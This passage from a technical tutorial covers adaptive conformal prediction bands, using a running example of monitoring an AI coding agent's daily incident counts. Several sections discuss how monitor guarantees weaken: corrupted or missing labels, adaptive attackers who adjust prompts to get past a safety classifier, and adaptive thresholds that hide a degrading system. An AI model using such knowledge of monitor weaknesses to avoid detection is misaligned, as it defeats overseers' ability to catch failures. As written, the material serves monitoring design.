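The argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if the days are dependent, the model has changed or the calibration set is poor. It would hold even if an adversary chose each day's count after seeing the band. The equation for α_{T+1} also shows that today's level depends on how many misses there have been, but not on when they happened. Too many misses eventually make the band unlimited, while too few eventually force a miss.

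### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the company knows whether each band contained the true count. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumption often goes unstated and can be broken by labelling mistakes, inconsistent supervision, communication failures and deliberate manipulation. Suppose the reviewers overlook one incident in five. ACI will then keep the recorded count inside the band on 90% of days. With a small step size, the true count will fall inside the band on only about 83% of calm days, because ACI has tuned the band to counts that are too low.

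ACI also needs a label for every band. The coding company has these because its reviewers label 200 random sessions a day regardless of the band, but many monitors lack such labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) tested ACI on a safety monitor that sorts prompts into 14 categories, one safe and 13 for different kinds of risk. They gave ACI the true label after every prediction and compared it with their own method, which either makes a prediction or asks for a label, but never both. Their method saw labels for only about 5% of prompts, yet its sets of possible categories were only somewhat larger than ACI's at similar coverage.

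The guarantee weakens much more when labels are missing. On the 6,404 prompts rewritten to get past safeguards, their formula allows expected coverage to fall about 25 percentage points below the chosen level. ACI's bound for the same number of updates, with a 90% target and γ = 0.005, is about 3 points.

Late labels weaken the guarantee in a simpler way. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that a delay of τ steps splits ACI into τ separate, interleaved sequences. If the coding company's labels took a week, Monday's result would adjust only the following Monday's band, and likewise for each other day. Each sequence would have its own long-run guarantee but only a seventh of the updates, so the overall bound would be seven times looser.

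Finally, the company has to apply every update to α_t in full, even when α_t reaches zero and the dashboard shows an unlimited band. *SPLICE* (Zinflou, 2026) instead keeps α_t between 0.001 and 0.999 in a system that fills 91-day gaps in hourly records, mostly of electricity use. Such limits break the proof, because the updates no longer sum to the total change in α_t and the band can keep missing even at its widest setting. In the coding example, the same limits would stop the band at "0 to 8", which misses on 41% of days after the model update.

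ACI still helped in Zinflou's tests, achieving 93% to 95% coverage against a 95% target, while a fixed calibration fell short by up to 7.5 points. But with the same step size of 0.01, the unmodified rule would guarantee at least 94.7% coverage over the 2,184 hours of a gap. The limits on α_t may explain why some results fell below that.

### What the guarantee is worth after a year

The published bound sets the same limit on too many misses as on too few, which makes it look weaker than it is. At a 90% target with one update a day and γ = 0.005, it allows the miss rate after a year to differ from 10% by up to 50 percentage points. Read literally, that permits coverage as low as 40%.

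The same proof gives a much tighter limit on excess misses, which are the error that matters. The number of misses above target can't exceed (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is low because α_t starts only 0.1 above zero. The large figure limits how far misses can fall below target, and it is larger because α_t can rise by 0.9 before the band becomes empty.

| Updates in a year | γ | Published bound | Most misses above target | Lowest possible coverage |
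|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 (one a day) | 0.005 | 0.50 | 21 | 84.2% |
| 365 (one a day) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 89.2% |
| 73,000 (200 a day) | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 21 | 89.97% |

The last row would apply if the company issued a band for each audited session, such as one for the number of minutes a reviewer will need. The number of extra misses doesn't depend on how long ACI runs, so more frequent updates spread the same 21 misses over more bands. A daily dashboard with a small step size gets little from the guarantee in its first year.

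A larger step size γ looks better in this table, but it makes the band's width fluctuate more. Choosing γ, including with later methods that do so automatically, therefore involves considering more than the long-run bound.

### One miss outweighs nine hits

At a 90% target, one miss lowers α_t by as much as nine hits raise it, so α_t has no net change when exactly one day in ten is a miss. This is a more sensible way to narrow a bound than cutting it by 5% after every quiet week, because the amount of narrowing after quiet days depends on the coverage stated on the dashboard.

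At a 99% target, a miss moves α_t 99 times as far as a hit does, so with daily updates it takes more than three months of hits to undo a single miss. Suppose the company starts at that target with γ = 0.005 and has three misses in its first three days. After the third, α_t is −0.00485 and each hit raises it by only 0.00005, so the band stays unlimited for 97 days. At a 90% target, an unlimited band lasts at most nine days, whatever the step size. A company that wants 99% coverage from daily data should therefore expect long stretches when ACI's band is unlimited and gives no information.

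The ratio applies to the level α_t, and the effect on the band's width depends on where the level starts. In the five-day example, one miss left the band unchanged, the next widened it by two incidents, and another could have made it unlimited. The top of the band depends on the rarest days in the calibration set, so equal steps in α_t change the width more as α_t approaches zero.

ACI never settles, because α_t moves after every outcome. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step size and independent data from an unchanging source, the band is certain to become so wide that it always covers, and so narrow that it never does, infinitely many times each. These extremes can be very rare. For the coding agent in calm conditions with γ = 0.05, I calculate that the band would be unlimited on about one day in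 a thousand and empty far less often. The everyday switching between "0 to 3" and "0 to 4" matters more.

The guarantee requires some of this movement. Even a perfect band, with exactly a 10% chance of missing each day, would by luck exceed the target number of misses by more than three in about 30% of years. ACI with γ = 0.05 prevents this, but only by widening the band after an unlucky run, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

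Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when this drawback is unavoidable. Suppose the guarantee lets the gap between the actual and target number of misses grow at least as fast as √T, which is about 19 misses after a year of daily updates. A method can then meet the guarantee and still track the ideal band on stable data about as well as ordinary split conformal prediction does. Under any tighter guarantee, the method must depart from the ideal band more often.

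They also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It issues the ordinary split conformal band and counts the misses. It substitutes an unlimited or empty band only when the next outcome could push the count past its limit. In simulations with stable data, this method stayed closer to the ideal band than ACI did under the same long-run guarantee.

Stable data, however, is the easy case for AI monitoring. After a model update, the ordinary band would still rely mostly on old data, and the method would meet its guarantee largely by issuing unlimited bands. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep bands informative when conditions drift.

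### The stock-market experiment

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of stock prices, measured as the square of each day's return. They forecast it with GARCH, a standard model in which large price moves tend to follow other large moves. They refitted the model each day to the last 1,250 trading days, or about five years. The score was the forecast error divided by the forecast, and they set the band using the scores from those same 1,250 days. The target coverage was 90% and γ was 0.005.

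The comparison method was identical, including the daily updates to its calibration data, except that its level stayed at 90%. Its coverage over 500-day stretches strayed far from 90%, and it failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

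The main results overstate ACI's advantage, since Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them. But they report that ACI did well on all twelve. They found a similar pattern in county-level forecasts of the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties arranged by time zone to imitate the order of results on election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped when the time zone changed, but ACI's didn't.

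A 500-day average can hide a band's brief failures in a crisis. If the band missed on every trading day for a month and had normal coverage otherwise, 500-day coverage would fall by only about four percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ACI corrects failures lasting many months, but it provides little evidence about the worst weeks.

ACI's coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the plain forecast error as the score, without dividing it by the forecast. ACI works best when a good forecasting model has already removed most of the predictable variation.

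ACI can also correct a band that is too wide. *Green SARC* (2026), which is about controlling the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated a band on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The fixed band covered 98.8% of cases against a 90% target. ACI with γ = 0.02 narrowed the band and brought coverage down to 90.0%. The narrowing was justified because it responded to a long record of too few misses.

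### What can go wrong while the average is right

The long-run guarantee doesn't cover any particular day, although the proof does limit the misses in a given stretch. Suppose the coding agent has been calm, with α_t around 0.14, and then has a bad month. At most 6 of the next 30 bands can miss if γ = 0.05, but all 30 can if γ = 0.005. Even then, the company would still be within its guarantee for the year, because fewer misses in the other eleven months can offset the bad one.

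A band can also meet the guarantee overall while missing far too often in one group of cases. A band that holds every day from Tuesday to Sunday but on only 30% of Mondays has exactly 90% coverage overall. The company could run a separate ACI for Mondays, but it would get only 52 updates a year. With γ = 0.05, coverage on Mondays could still be nearly six points below target after a year, and with γ = 0.005 it could be 40 points below. The problem is worse for small customers, who may have few labelled sessions.

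ACI also doesn't account for the size of a miss. If the band is "0 to 4", a day with 5 incidents and a day with 150 each count as one miss and have the same effect on tomorrow's level. El Halabi and Brandt therefore also report an interval score, which is the width of the band plus a penalty for how far the outcome fell outside it. At a 90% target, the penalty is 20 points per unit of distance, so with this band a count of 5 would score 24 and a count of 22 would score 364.

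A band can also meet the guarantee without being useful, since even the rule that ignores the data meets it. In the other direction, Liang and colleagues prove that if coverage is close to the target on a typical day, long-run coverage must be at least as close.

This matters most when the band guides decisions about harm. Suppose the company assigns enough staff each day to handle the number of incidents at the top of the band, and in each of two years the band misses 36 times, giving 90% coverage. If every miss is by one incident in the first year and by 20 in the second, 36 incidents wait until the next day in the first year and 720 in the second.

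Misses also tend to fall on the days when forecasts matter most. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used forecasts of Covid-19 deaths with 80% bands. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani found that during the winter wave of late 2020 and early 2021, the bands for California missed in 8 out of 10 weeks because the model kept predicting too few deaths. Their method, which combines the direct update with a second model that predicts the forecast's errors, reduced this to 3 weeks out of 10. Even with its long-run guarantee, the method missed more often during the wave than the 2 weeks in 10 expected of an 80% band.

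## Choosing how fast the bounds adapt

ACI has one setting, the step size γ, and no value of it suits both a calm month and a bad one. Suppose the coding company uses only counts from the calm period as its calibration set, and the working miss rate α_t is 0.14, a typical calm value. Two step sizes then behave like this:

| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two misses close together in a calm period | The band stays at "0 to 4" | The band widens to "0 to 5" |
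| The month after the model update | The band stays at "0 to 4" for about three weeks and misses on nine days in ten | After four misses, the band is unlimited for nine days |

A smaller step size γ makes the band steadier but slower to follow changes. Gui and colleagues note that, on stable data, the band's limit fluctuates around its ideal value on a scale proportional to the square root of γ. Halving the fluctuation therefore requires a γ one quarter as large, and the band then needs four times as many misses to follow a change.

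At a 4% incident rate, a band of 0 to 12 covers 94% of days, but the band does not settle there with either step size because the calibration set contains only calm days, with no counts near 12. The calibration set therefore affects how fast a band adapts, as does the step size γ.

### Running several step sizes at once

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), which removes the need to choose a single step size γ. It runs several copies of ACI at once, each with a different γ, and gives more weight to the copies that have done well recently.

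To compare the copies, DtACI needs to know how far off each one was. After each outcome it computes the largest miss rate at which the band would still have contained that outcome. For a day with 8 incidents this is about 0.001, because only one calm day in a thousand has that many. At a 90% target, a copy whose α_t was higher than this value missed, and its loss is 0.9 times the difference. A copy whose α_t was lower covered the outcome, and its loss is 0.1 times the difference. Each day then goes as follows:

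1. Pick one copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and publish its band.
2. Observe the outcome and multiply each copy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how much a loss counts.
3. Take a small share σ of the total weight and divide it equally among all the copies.
4. Update each copy's α_t with its own step size, according to whether its own band missed.

Suppose a few days after the update a slow copy is still at 0.13 while a fast one has fallen to 0.005. On a day with 8 incidents, the slow copy's loss is about 0.116 and the fast copy's is 0.004. With η = 3, an invented value, the slow copy's weight relative to the fast one's falls by almost 30% after one such day and by more than 80% after five.

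Step 3 keeps a fast copy from losing nearly all its weight during a long calm period. An earlier method, AgACI by Zaffran and colleagues, gives similar importance to all past losses. That works well if conditions change at a constant pace, because the method can settle on the best step size. But if an abrupt change follows a long period of slow drift, AgACI can take too long to favor a larger step.

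DtACI replaces the single setting γ with two, η and σ. Gibbs and Candès argue that this is an improvement because the best γ depends on an unknown rate of change, while a single choice of η and σ did well in a wide variety of tests. DtACI's random draw is awkward for a dashboard, since two offices with the same data could see different bands. AgACI avoids this by using a weighted average of the copies' levels.

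Bastani and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that ACI may reach its target only by reacting to past mistakes, with bands that are alternately too wide and too narrow. With γ = 0.05, the coding agent's band alternates this way after the update. Gibbs and Candès report evidence that DtACI did not do so in their experiments.

### Starting new learners every day

In DtACI, every copy runs for the whole period. Bhatnagar and colleagues object that such copies are never really local, and that DtACI's near-optimal guarantee holds for stretches of one fixed length but not for all lengths at once. Their method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), starts a new learner at every step and runs it for only a limited time.

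A learner's lifetime is a constant times the largest power of two that divides the number of the step on which it starts. If the constant is 1, a learner that starts on day 61 lasts one day, one that starts on day 62 lasts two, and one that starts on day 64 lasts 64. The day-64 learner runs through the rest of the bad month, and the calm period affects it only through its starting point, which is the last published band. After a year, at most eight learners are active at once.

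The published band is a weighted average of the active learners' bands. A new learner starts with no weight and gains some when its losses are lower than those of the published band. This matters because a new learner's band moves erratically at first. Its first step is about 58% of the largest possible score, and its steps shrink as outcomes accumulate. If daily counts could reach 30, the first outcome would move the learner's band by about 17 incidents.

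Over any stretch of k steps, the method's regret against the best single width for that stretch grows roughly as √k. The average regret per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so the guarantee is much stronger for a bad quarter than for a bad week. The guarantee also doesn't imply good coverage, which Bhatnagar and colleagues prove separately.

### Adding a memory and a forecast

Conformal PID control, by Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, is named after the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. It adds two terms to quantile tracking, the version of ACI that moves the top of the band directly.

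The integral term responds to the excess, which is the total number of misses above target. A correction proportional to the excess would add nothing new, because quantile tracking already sets the top of the band to its starting value plus η times the excess. The correction therefore has to be nonlinear, with little effect while the excess is small and a large effect when it is large. Suppose η is 0.2 incidents and the integral term adds one incident for each excess miss beyond the fifth. If all ten bands after the update miss, the excess is nine. Quantile tracking has then raised the top of the band by 1.8 incidents, and the integral term adds another four.

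The predictive term comes from a second model that forecasts the next score. It is the only part that can widen the band before the first miss. The coding company knows when it will release a model update, so it could give the second model the release date. But the second model can learn the effect of an update only from past updates, and a company that has had two or three of them has little data to train it on. This approach improved Covid-19 forecasts, but their errors were more regular.

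### Shrinking the step over time

With a fixed step size, even stable data eventually produce runs of hits or misses long enough to make the band empty or all-inclusive. To prevent this, Angelopoulos and colleagues shrink the step size over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6) at time t.

The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the band can reach the right width from any starting point, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the fluctuations die out. Steps of t^(−a) meet both conditions when a is above 1/2 and no more than 1. On independent data from an unchanging source, the band's limit then converges to its ideal value, which is 4 for the coding agent. The published band would still switch between "0 to 3" and "0 to 4", because the limit can approach 4 from either side and counts are whole numbers.

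The drawback is that a shrinking step adapts slowly when conditions change. Suppose the company starts with a step of one incident on day 1 and shrinks it as t^(−0.6). By day 61 the step is less than 0.09 incidents. Even if all thirty bands in the bad month missed, the top of the band would rise by only about two incidents, making the band "0 to 6".

The long-run guarantee also becomes weaker. The gap between the average miss rate and the target is now at most (B + η₁)/(η_T × T), where B is again the largest possible score and η₁ and η_T are the first and latest steps. For daily counts of at most 30, this limit after a year rises from 8.5 percentage points to more than 100, so it guarantees nothing. The proof still holds if the company returns to a larger step when it suspects a change, as long as these resets are rare and the steps do not become too small in between.

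### Recomputing old errors

None of these methods revises the calibration set. When a forecasting model learns from new data, its old errors stay in the set unchanged, including the large ones it made just after a change. Those errors can keep a band too wide long after the model has adjusted.

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute every error in the calibration set after each new outcome. For each old case, they ask what today's model would have predicted had it learned from all the other recent cases but not from that one. For some forecasting models, the answer needs no refitting:

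adjusted error = (outcome − current forecast) / (1 − influence)

A case's influence is the weight its own outcome has in its forecast. If the current model's forecast for a case is off by 0.8 and the case's influence is 0.2, the adjusted error is 1.0.

In one simulation, Jun and Ohn generated 1,000 cases from a linear relationship that changed abruptly after case 250. They compared the same forecasting model with and without the adjustment, at a 90% target, and averaged the results over 50 runs:

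| Rule for the level | Coverage and width without adjustment | Coverage and width with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ACI | 95.5%, 4.13 | 90.5%, 2.89 |
| DtACI | 95.2%, 4.16 | 90.4%, 2.92 |
| SAOCP | 94.5%, 3.87 | 91.3%, 3.04 |

Without the adjustment, the choice among these three rules changed the width by at most 7%. The adjustment reduced the width by 21% to 30% and brought coverage closer to the target. In a second simulation with a curved relationship, it reduced the width under ACI by 19%. At least in these tests, stale errors were a bigger problem than the choice of step size.

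The shortcut works only for linear smoothers, a family of models whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes. Computing time per step grows with the square of the number of cases in the window, and Jun and Ohn found that the choice of window strongly affects the results. The adjustment also would not change the coding company's present band, which is based on raw daily counts and has no forecasts to recompute. To benefit, the company would first need a model that predicts the count from inputs such as traffic, customer mix and agent version.

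### What a tight guarantee costs in calm periods

A company also has to decide how closely the number of misses must follow the target. Gui and colleagues express this as an exponent β between 0 and 1. After T bands, the average miss rate must be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, whatever the data, so the number of misses can differ from its target by at most a constant times T^(1−β).

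They measure the cost of such a guarantee on stable data, by comparing a method's bands with those of an ideal method that knows the true distribution. The cost is the number of outcomes that fall inside one method's band and outside the other's. The lowest achievable cost grows as √T for any β up to 1/2, and as T^β above that. For T = 10,000, without the constants, the rates are:

| β | Misses may stray by | Lowest achievable cost | Cost of ACI |
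|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

These figures are growth rates, so they don't predict how any one deployment will go. The β = 1 row is ACI with a constant step, and the rows above it use steps that shrink as t^(−(1−β)). A constant-step band disagrees with the ideal band on a steady fraction of occasions for as long as it runs.

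The change comes at 1/2 because even the ideal band's misses vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.09T) at a 90% target, or 30 misses in 10,000 bands. A guarantee tighter than this variation must repeatedly override good bands, even when the method knows the true distribution. Below 1/2, the remaining loss of √T comes from learning the right width from past data and is present even without a guarantee.

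Some companies may want a stricter promise, that the number of misses never exceeds its quota. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of an inspection team that can make one emergency correction for every ten parts. If the team runs out of corrections today, it can't use next month's surplus. At a 90% target, the quota doesn't reach one miss until the tenth band, so the first nine bands must be infinitely wide.

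Liu works out how much extra width such a rule requires on stable data, even for someone who knows the true distribution. The answer depends on when the company adds up the extra width:

| When the extra width is measured | Lowest achievable growth |
|---|---|
| At an end date known in advance | log T |
| At the worst date for the average deployment | T^(1/3) |
| At the worst date in each deployment, picked afterwards | √T |

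All three grow more slowly than T, so the extra width per band goes to zero. These rates depend on conditions linking width to coverage, which Liu could not confirm for real data, but experiments with house prices suggest that the extra width is modest. ACI on its own exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding a guard that issued an unlimited band whenever another miss could break the quota prevented every violation. It made the bands 2.9% wider on average with one forecasting model and 4.1% wider with another.

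A guard has a much larger downside after a change. If the coding company had used up its quota by day 60, it would be allowed only three misses in the next thirty days, so the guard would make the band unlimited for most of the month.

Neither Gui and colleagues nor Liu guarantees narrow bands on arbitrary data. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, shows that if a method keeps its average width within a fixed multiple of the best single band in hindsight on every sequence, it must make several times the target number of misses on some sequences. That factor grows with the range of possible widths. Some of these sequences are stable, and a method designed for stable data would avoid the extra misses on them. No single method can therefore be the best in both settings, so a company has to decide how much performance on stable data to give up for protection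 on arbitrary data.

### When labels arrive late

A delay of τ steps splits ACI into τ separate sequences only if each late result adjusts a single later band, as in the version that El Halabi and Brandt study. A company could instead apply every late result to one shared level as soon as it arrives. This limits excess misses more tightly, because a band can miss only while the level is zero or higher, and at most τ results are outstanding at that point. At a 90% target, misses exceed the target number by at most 0.1/γ + 0.9τ. With labels a week late and γ = 0.02, this is about 11 misses, compared with 41 for seven separate sequences.

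Sharing the level doesn't make the labels arrive sooner. The first seven bands after the coding agent's update would be the same under either version, because no results from the new model would have arrived yet.

El Halabi and Brandt also derive a formula for the step size. Call the right level the value of α_t that would give exactly the target coverage on a given day. The step size that minimizes their bound on the coverage error is

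γ = √(2 × average change in the right level over τ steps)

For lasting changes, a longer delay makes the average change larger, so the formula gives a larger step. For short-lived disturbances, increasing the step with the delay works badly, as the paper's own simulations show. In these, each forecast error partly carried over into the next, and the length of the carry-over varied. When the delay was much shorter than the carry-over, large steps gave the best balance of width and misses. Once the delay was about as long as the carry-over, the best step fell sharply, often to the smallest value tried. The disturbance was over by the time its label arrived, so reacting to it only added noise.

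When the errors were independent and came from an unchanging source, the bounds had nothing to adapt to. Raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 then worsened the average interval score by about 7%, regardless of the delay, and did not improve coverage.

In simulations of abrupt, lasting changes, the typical error jumped and stayed at its new level for 800 steps. Longer delays generally caused deeper drops in coverage, but the drops didn't always last longer. After the largest jump in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 steps with a delay of 40, probably because El Halabi and Brandt chose a larger γ for the longer delay. They measured coverage over the previous 100 steps, which by itself accounts for much of these recovery times.

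Recovery speed also depended on the size of the calibration set. When the average error jumped, keeping the last 100 errors instead of the last 250 gave a faster recovery in 24 of 28 settings. When only the spread of the errors grew, keeping the last 250 was faster in 27 of 35 settings. The best window size and the best γ depend on each other, so a company that shortens its calibration window should choose γ again.

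### When most labels never arrive

If only a random sample of outcomes is labelled, ACI can update on those and skip the rest. The guarantee then covers the labelled cases, and because the sample is random, it also gives some evidence about the others. If reviewers label only flagged cases, the guarantee covers only those.

Skalse and colleagues handle a harder situation, in which labels come only from cases where the monitor makes no prediction. Their method keeps a running score for each possible threshold. On a small random fraction ε of cases, it obtains the label and calculates how every threshold would have performed. A threshold gets a reward if its set would have contained the true label, and a larger reward if the threshold is tight. The method divides the shortfall from a perfect reward by ε, so that each labelled case also counts for the unlabelled ones. Between labels, it picks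 thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.

The fraction of cases that need labels falls as the number of cases T grows, in proportion to T^(−1/3), and so does the largest possible shortfall in expected coverage. With the 32 thresholds that Skalse and colleagues used in their comparison with ACI, the formulas give:

| Cases | Share labelled | Labels needed | Largest shortfall in expected coverage |
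|---|---|---|---|
| 6,404 | 5.4% | 345 | 25 points |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 4.7 points |
| 3.65 million | 0.65% | 23,700 | 3.1 points |

The top row is the paper's test on prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. The bottom row is a year of the coding agent's traffic at 10,000 sessions a day, which would need about 65 labels a day. The company already labels 200 a day, so it has enough to use this method for a set-valued judgment about each session, such as which kinds of incident it might contain, but the method would not produce the band for tomorrow's count.

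The tests on safety prompts also show how much precision this loses. The underlying classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on the rewritten ones. With eight thresholds to choose from, the sets for the rewritten prompts contained an average of 5.75 of the 14 categories and included the true one 77.6% of the time. With 64 thresholds, the average size fell to 2.99 categories and coverage fell to 72.1%. A reviewer would probably find the smaller sets much more useful, despite the lower coverage.

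The guarantee assumes that the sequence of prompts does not depend on what the monitor does. This assumption holds for prompts written in advance, however hostile, but fails when an attacker watches which prompts get through and adjusts the next one. Safety monitors have to be designed for such attackers.

### A procedure for choosing γ

If the company can estimate how often conditions change, the formula from El Halabi and Brandt gives a starting value for γ. At a 90% target, the right level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below zero, so a change for the worse moves it by at most 0.1. If such a change, or the return from one, happens once every N updates, the level moves by at most 0.1/N per update on average, and the formula gives a γ of about √(0.2/N).

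1. Count the labelled outcomes that will update the band each day.
2. Estimate from release notes and past incidents how often lasting changes occur, and multiply the number of days between them by the number of updates per day to get N.
3. Compute γ = √(0.2/N).
4. If labels arrive τ updates late and changes usually last much longer than that, multiply γ by √τ. If most disturbances are over before their labels arrive, keep γ small and don't try to follow them.
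5. Check how many misses in a row would make the band unlimited, and how many misses above target the step size permits. Liu gives the largest permitted excess as 0.1/γ + 0.9, rounded up, for prompt labels.

For the coding company, the results with prompt labels would be:

| Updates and changes | N | γ | Misses in a row until the band is unlimited | Most misses above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
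| One update a day, a change every 60 days | 60 | 0.058 | 2 | 3 |
| One update a day, a change every year | 365 | 0.023 | 5 | 6 |
| 200 updates a day, a change every 60 days | 12,000 | 0.004 | 28 | 26 |
| 200 updates a day, a change every year | 73,000 | 0.0017 | 68 | 62 |

The top row fails the check in step 5. Even a band with exactly 90% coverage misses twice in a row about once every hundred days, and each time the dashboard would show an unlimited band for no good reason. With daily counts and a change every two months, no fixed γ is both fast and steady. The company could use DtACI, or keep γ near 0.02 and return to a larger step when it releases an update.

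It could also issue bands more often, such as one for each audited session's review time. In the table, 200 updates a day allow a much smaller γ, and 28 misses take only a fraction of a day. But this helps only if reviewers return labels promptly. If all 200 labels arrive at the end of the day, the delay is up to 200 updates, and step 4 raises γ from 0.004 back to 0.058. The per-session outcome also has to respond to the change. A rise in incidents from 1% to 4% affects only three sessions in a hundred, so it might have little effect on a band for review times.

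The formula minimizes a loose upper limit on the error. With one update a day and one change a year, that limit allows a typical coverage error of about 15 percentage points, even if the miss rate changes no faster than α_t does. The company should therefore test several step sizes around the starting one on its own past data. El Halabi and Brandt use a sensible rule for choosing among them. They keep every step size whose average interval score is within 1% of the best, then choose the one with the lowest score among those whose intervals cover at least 89% of outcomes.

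## Responding to an abrupt change in conditions

On day 61 of the coding example, a model update raises the incident rate from 1% to 4%, and the coverage of the band "0 to 4" drops from 94.8% to 9.5%. A suitable band would now be "0 to 12", since "0 to 11" covers only 89% of days. The company has sixty days of labels from the old model and none from the new one.

### Why ACI needs new calibration data

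A finite ACI band can't extend beyond the largest score in its calibration set. If that set contains only calm days, and the largest count among them is 6, the widest finite band is "0 to 6", which covers 31% of days under the new model. ACI can still reach 90% coverage, but only by giving an unlimited band on about 85% of days.

With γ = 0.05, the first four misses make the band unlimited for nine days. It then returns to "0 to 6" for one day, probably misses, and becomes unlimited again. If every finite band misses, the dashboard shows an unlimited band on 24 of the month's 30 days. Coverage for the month is then 80%, all of it from unlimited bands, which give the engineer no information.

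Quantile tracking, the variant that moves the top of the band directly, can go past 6 but may take too long. With a step of 0.2 incidents, each miss raises the top by 0.18, so getting from 4 to 12 takes at least 45 misses, and the bad month has only 30 days. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) proves more generally that after a break, ACI's recovery time grows with the number of steps between the old threshold and the new one.

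A company may prefer to cap the band to keep an unlimited one off the dashboard, but ACI's proof doesn't hold with a cap. Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, show that long-run coverage survives a cap if the rule rarely tries to widen the band beyond it. A company can check this by keeping a running total of the widening that the cap blocks. For the coding company, each miss at the cap would add at most 0.045 to the total, which would hardly move in the calm period and start climbing within days of the update.

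So the company has to refresh the calibration set as well as the level, and even then the band adjusts with a lag. In *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025) combined ACI with a forecasting model that tracks hidden regimes, and overall coverage was between 89% and 91% on three datasets. They note that the stored errors still delay the band's response to a sudden shift, and that the guarantee doesn't apply within any one regime.

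### Adaptation can hide a failure

An adaptive band can keep its coverage on target while the system underneath gets much worse. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, show this with a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers. A small language model scored the ten options of multiple-choice questions, and partway through, the questions switched to a single subject. One version of the service adjusted its threshold after every outcome, and the other kept a fixed threshold:

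| Questions | Adaptive threshold: miss rate and average set | Fixed threshold: miss rate and average set |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 10.1%, 8.84 options | 12.6%, 8.63 options |
| Computer science | 10.2%, 8.54 options | 23.6%, 7.71 options |
| Philosophy | 10.7%, 8.89 options | 48.6%, 5.65 options |

On philosophy questions, the fixed system's miss rate was almost four times as high as before. The adaptive system's miss rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, so someone who watched only its coverage would barely have noticed the change.

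Watching the width would not have revealed the change here either, since the adaptive sets grew by only 0.05 options. The model's scores had shifted so that fewer options passed the old threshold, and the adaptive rule loosened its threshold just enough to keep the sets about the same size. In the coding example, the width does reveal the change, because the band becomes unlimited within a week. A dashboard should therefore show the width and the current threshold next to the coverage, but it also needs a reference that never adapts.

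The coding company's simplest reference is its old band. The company can keep "0 to 4" running in the background after day 60 and count how often the band misses. The band misses on 5.2% of calm days, so three misses in a row are very unusual, and an alarm that waits for them would go off falsely in only about 5% of calm years. After the update, the band misses on nine days in ten, and the alarm goes off after 3.7 days on average. This works because reviewers label 200 random sessions every day. However, the alarm doesn't distinguish a lasting change from a short burst, because any three bad days in a row set it off.

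### Testing whether new cases still resemble old ones

A conformal test martingale is a more general alarm. It tests whether new cases are still exchangeable with the old ones, which is the assumption behind split conformal prediction. Each new score gets a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the earlier ones don't help to predict the next. A hypothetical gambler, like the one who bets against a claimed incident rate, bets that this is false. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply her money by

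1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Setting ε to −1 pays off when p-values are small, which means that scores are unusually high. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 for any ε, so the usual 5% limit on ever reaching $20 applies.

Suppose she starts with $1 on the day of the coding agent's update and always sets ε to −1. The first day's p-value averages about 0.03, which multiplies her money by about 1.47. The multiplier then shrinks slowly, because each new high count joins the scores that later counts are ranked against, and she reaches $20 on about the ninth day. A real monitor will usually take longer, because the right start day and direction of the bet aren't known in advance and the money has to be split among the possibilities.

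*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed using these alarms to decide when to retrain a model. In one of its tests, on wine-quality data, the gambler's wealth started rising sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

An ordinary conformal test martingale can raise an alarm even when the loss of exchangeability is harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts patients' risk of sepsis. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the data have changed but the model may become more reliable. The plain-language summary of *WATCH* warns that too many alarms over harmless changes could create a "boy who cried wolf" effect.

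WATCH avoids many of them by reweighting past cases. If young patients have become twice as common, past young patients count twice as much in the ranking. The p-values then stay evenly spread as long as only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are accurate. A second martingale looks only at the inputs, and its alarm starts the reweighting. The two together suggest a diagnosis:

| Alarm on inputs | Main alarm, after reweighting | Likely cause |
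|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mild change in the inputs, which reweighting can handle |
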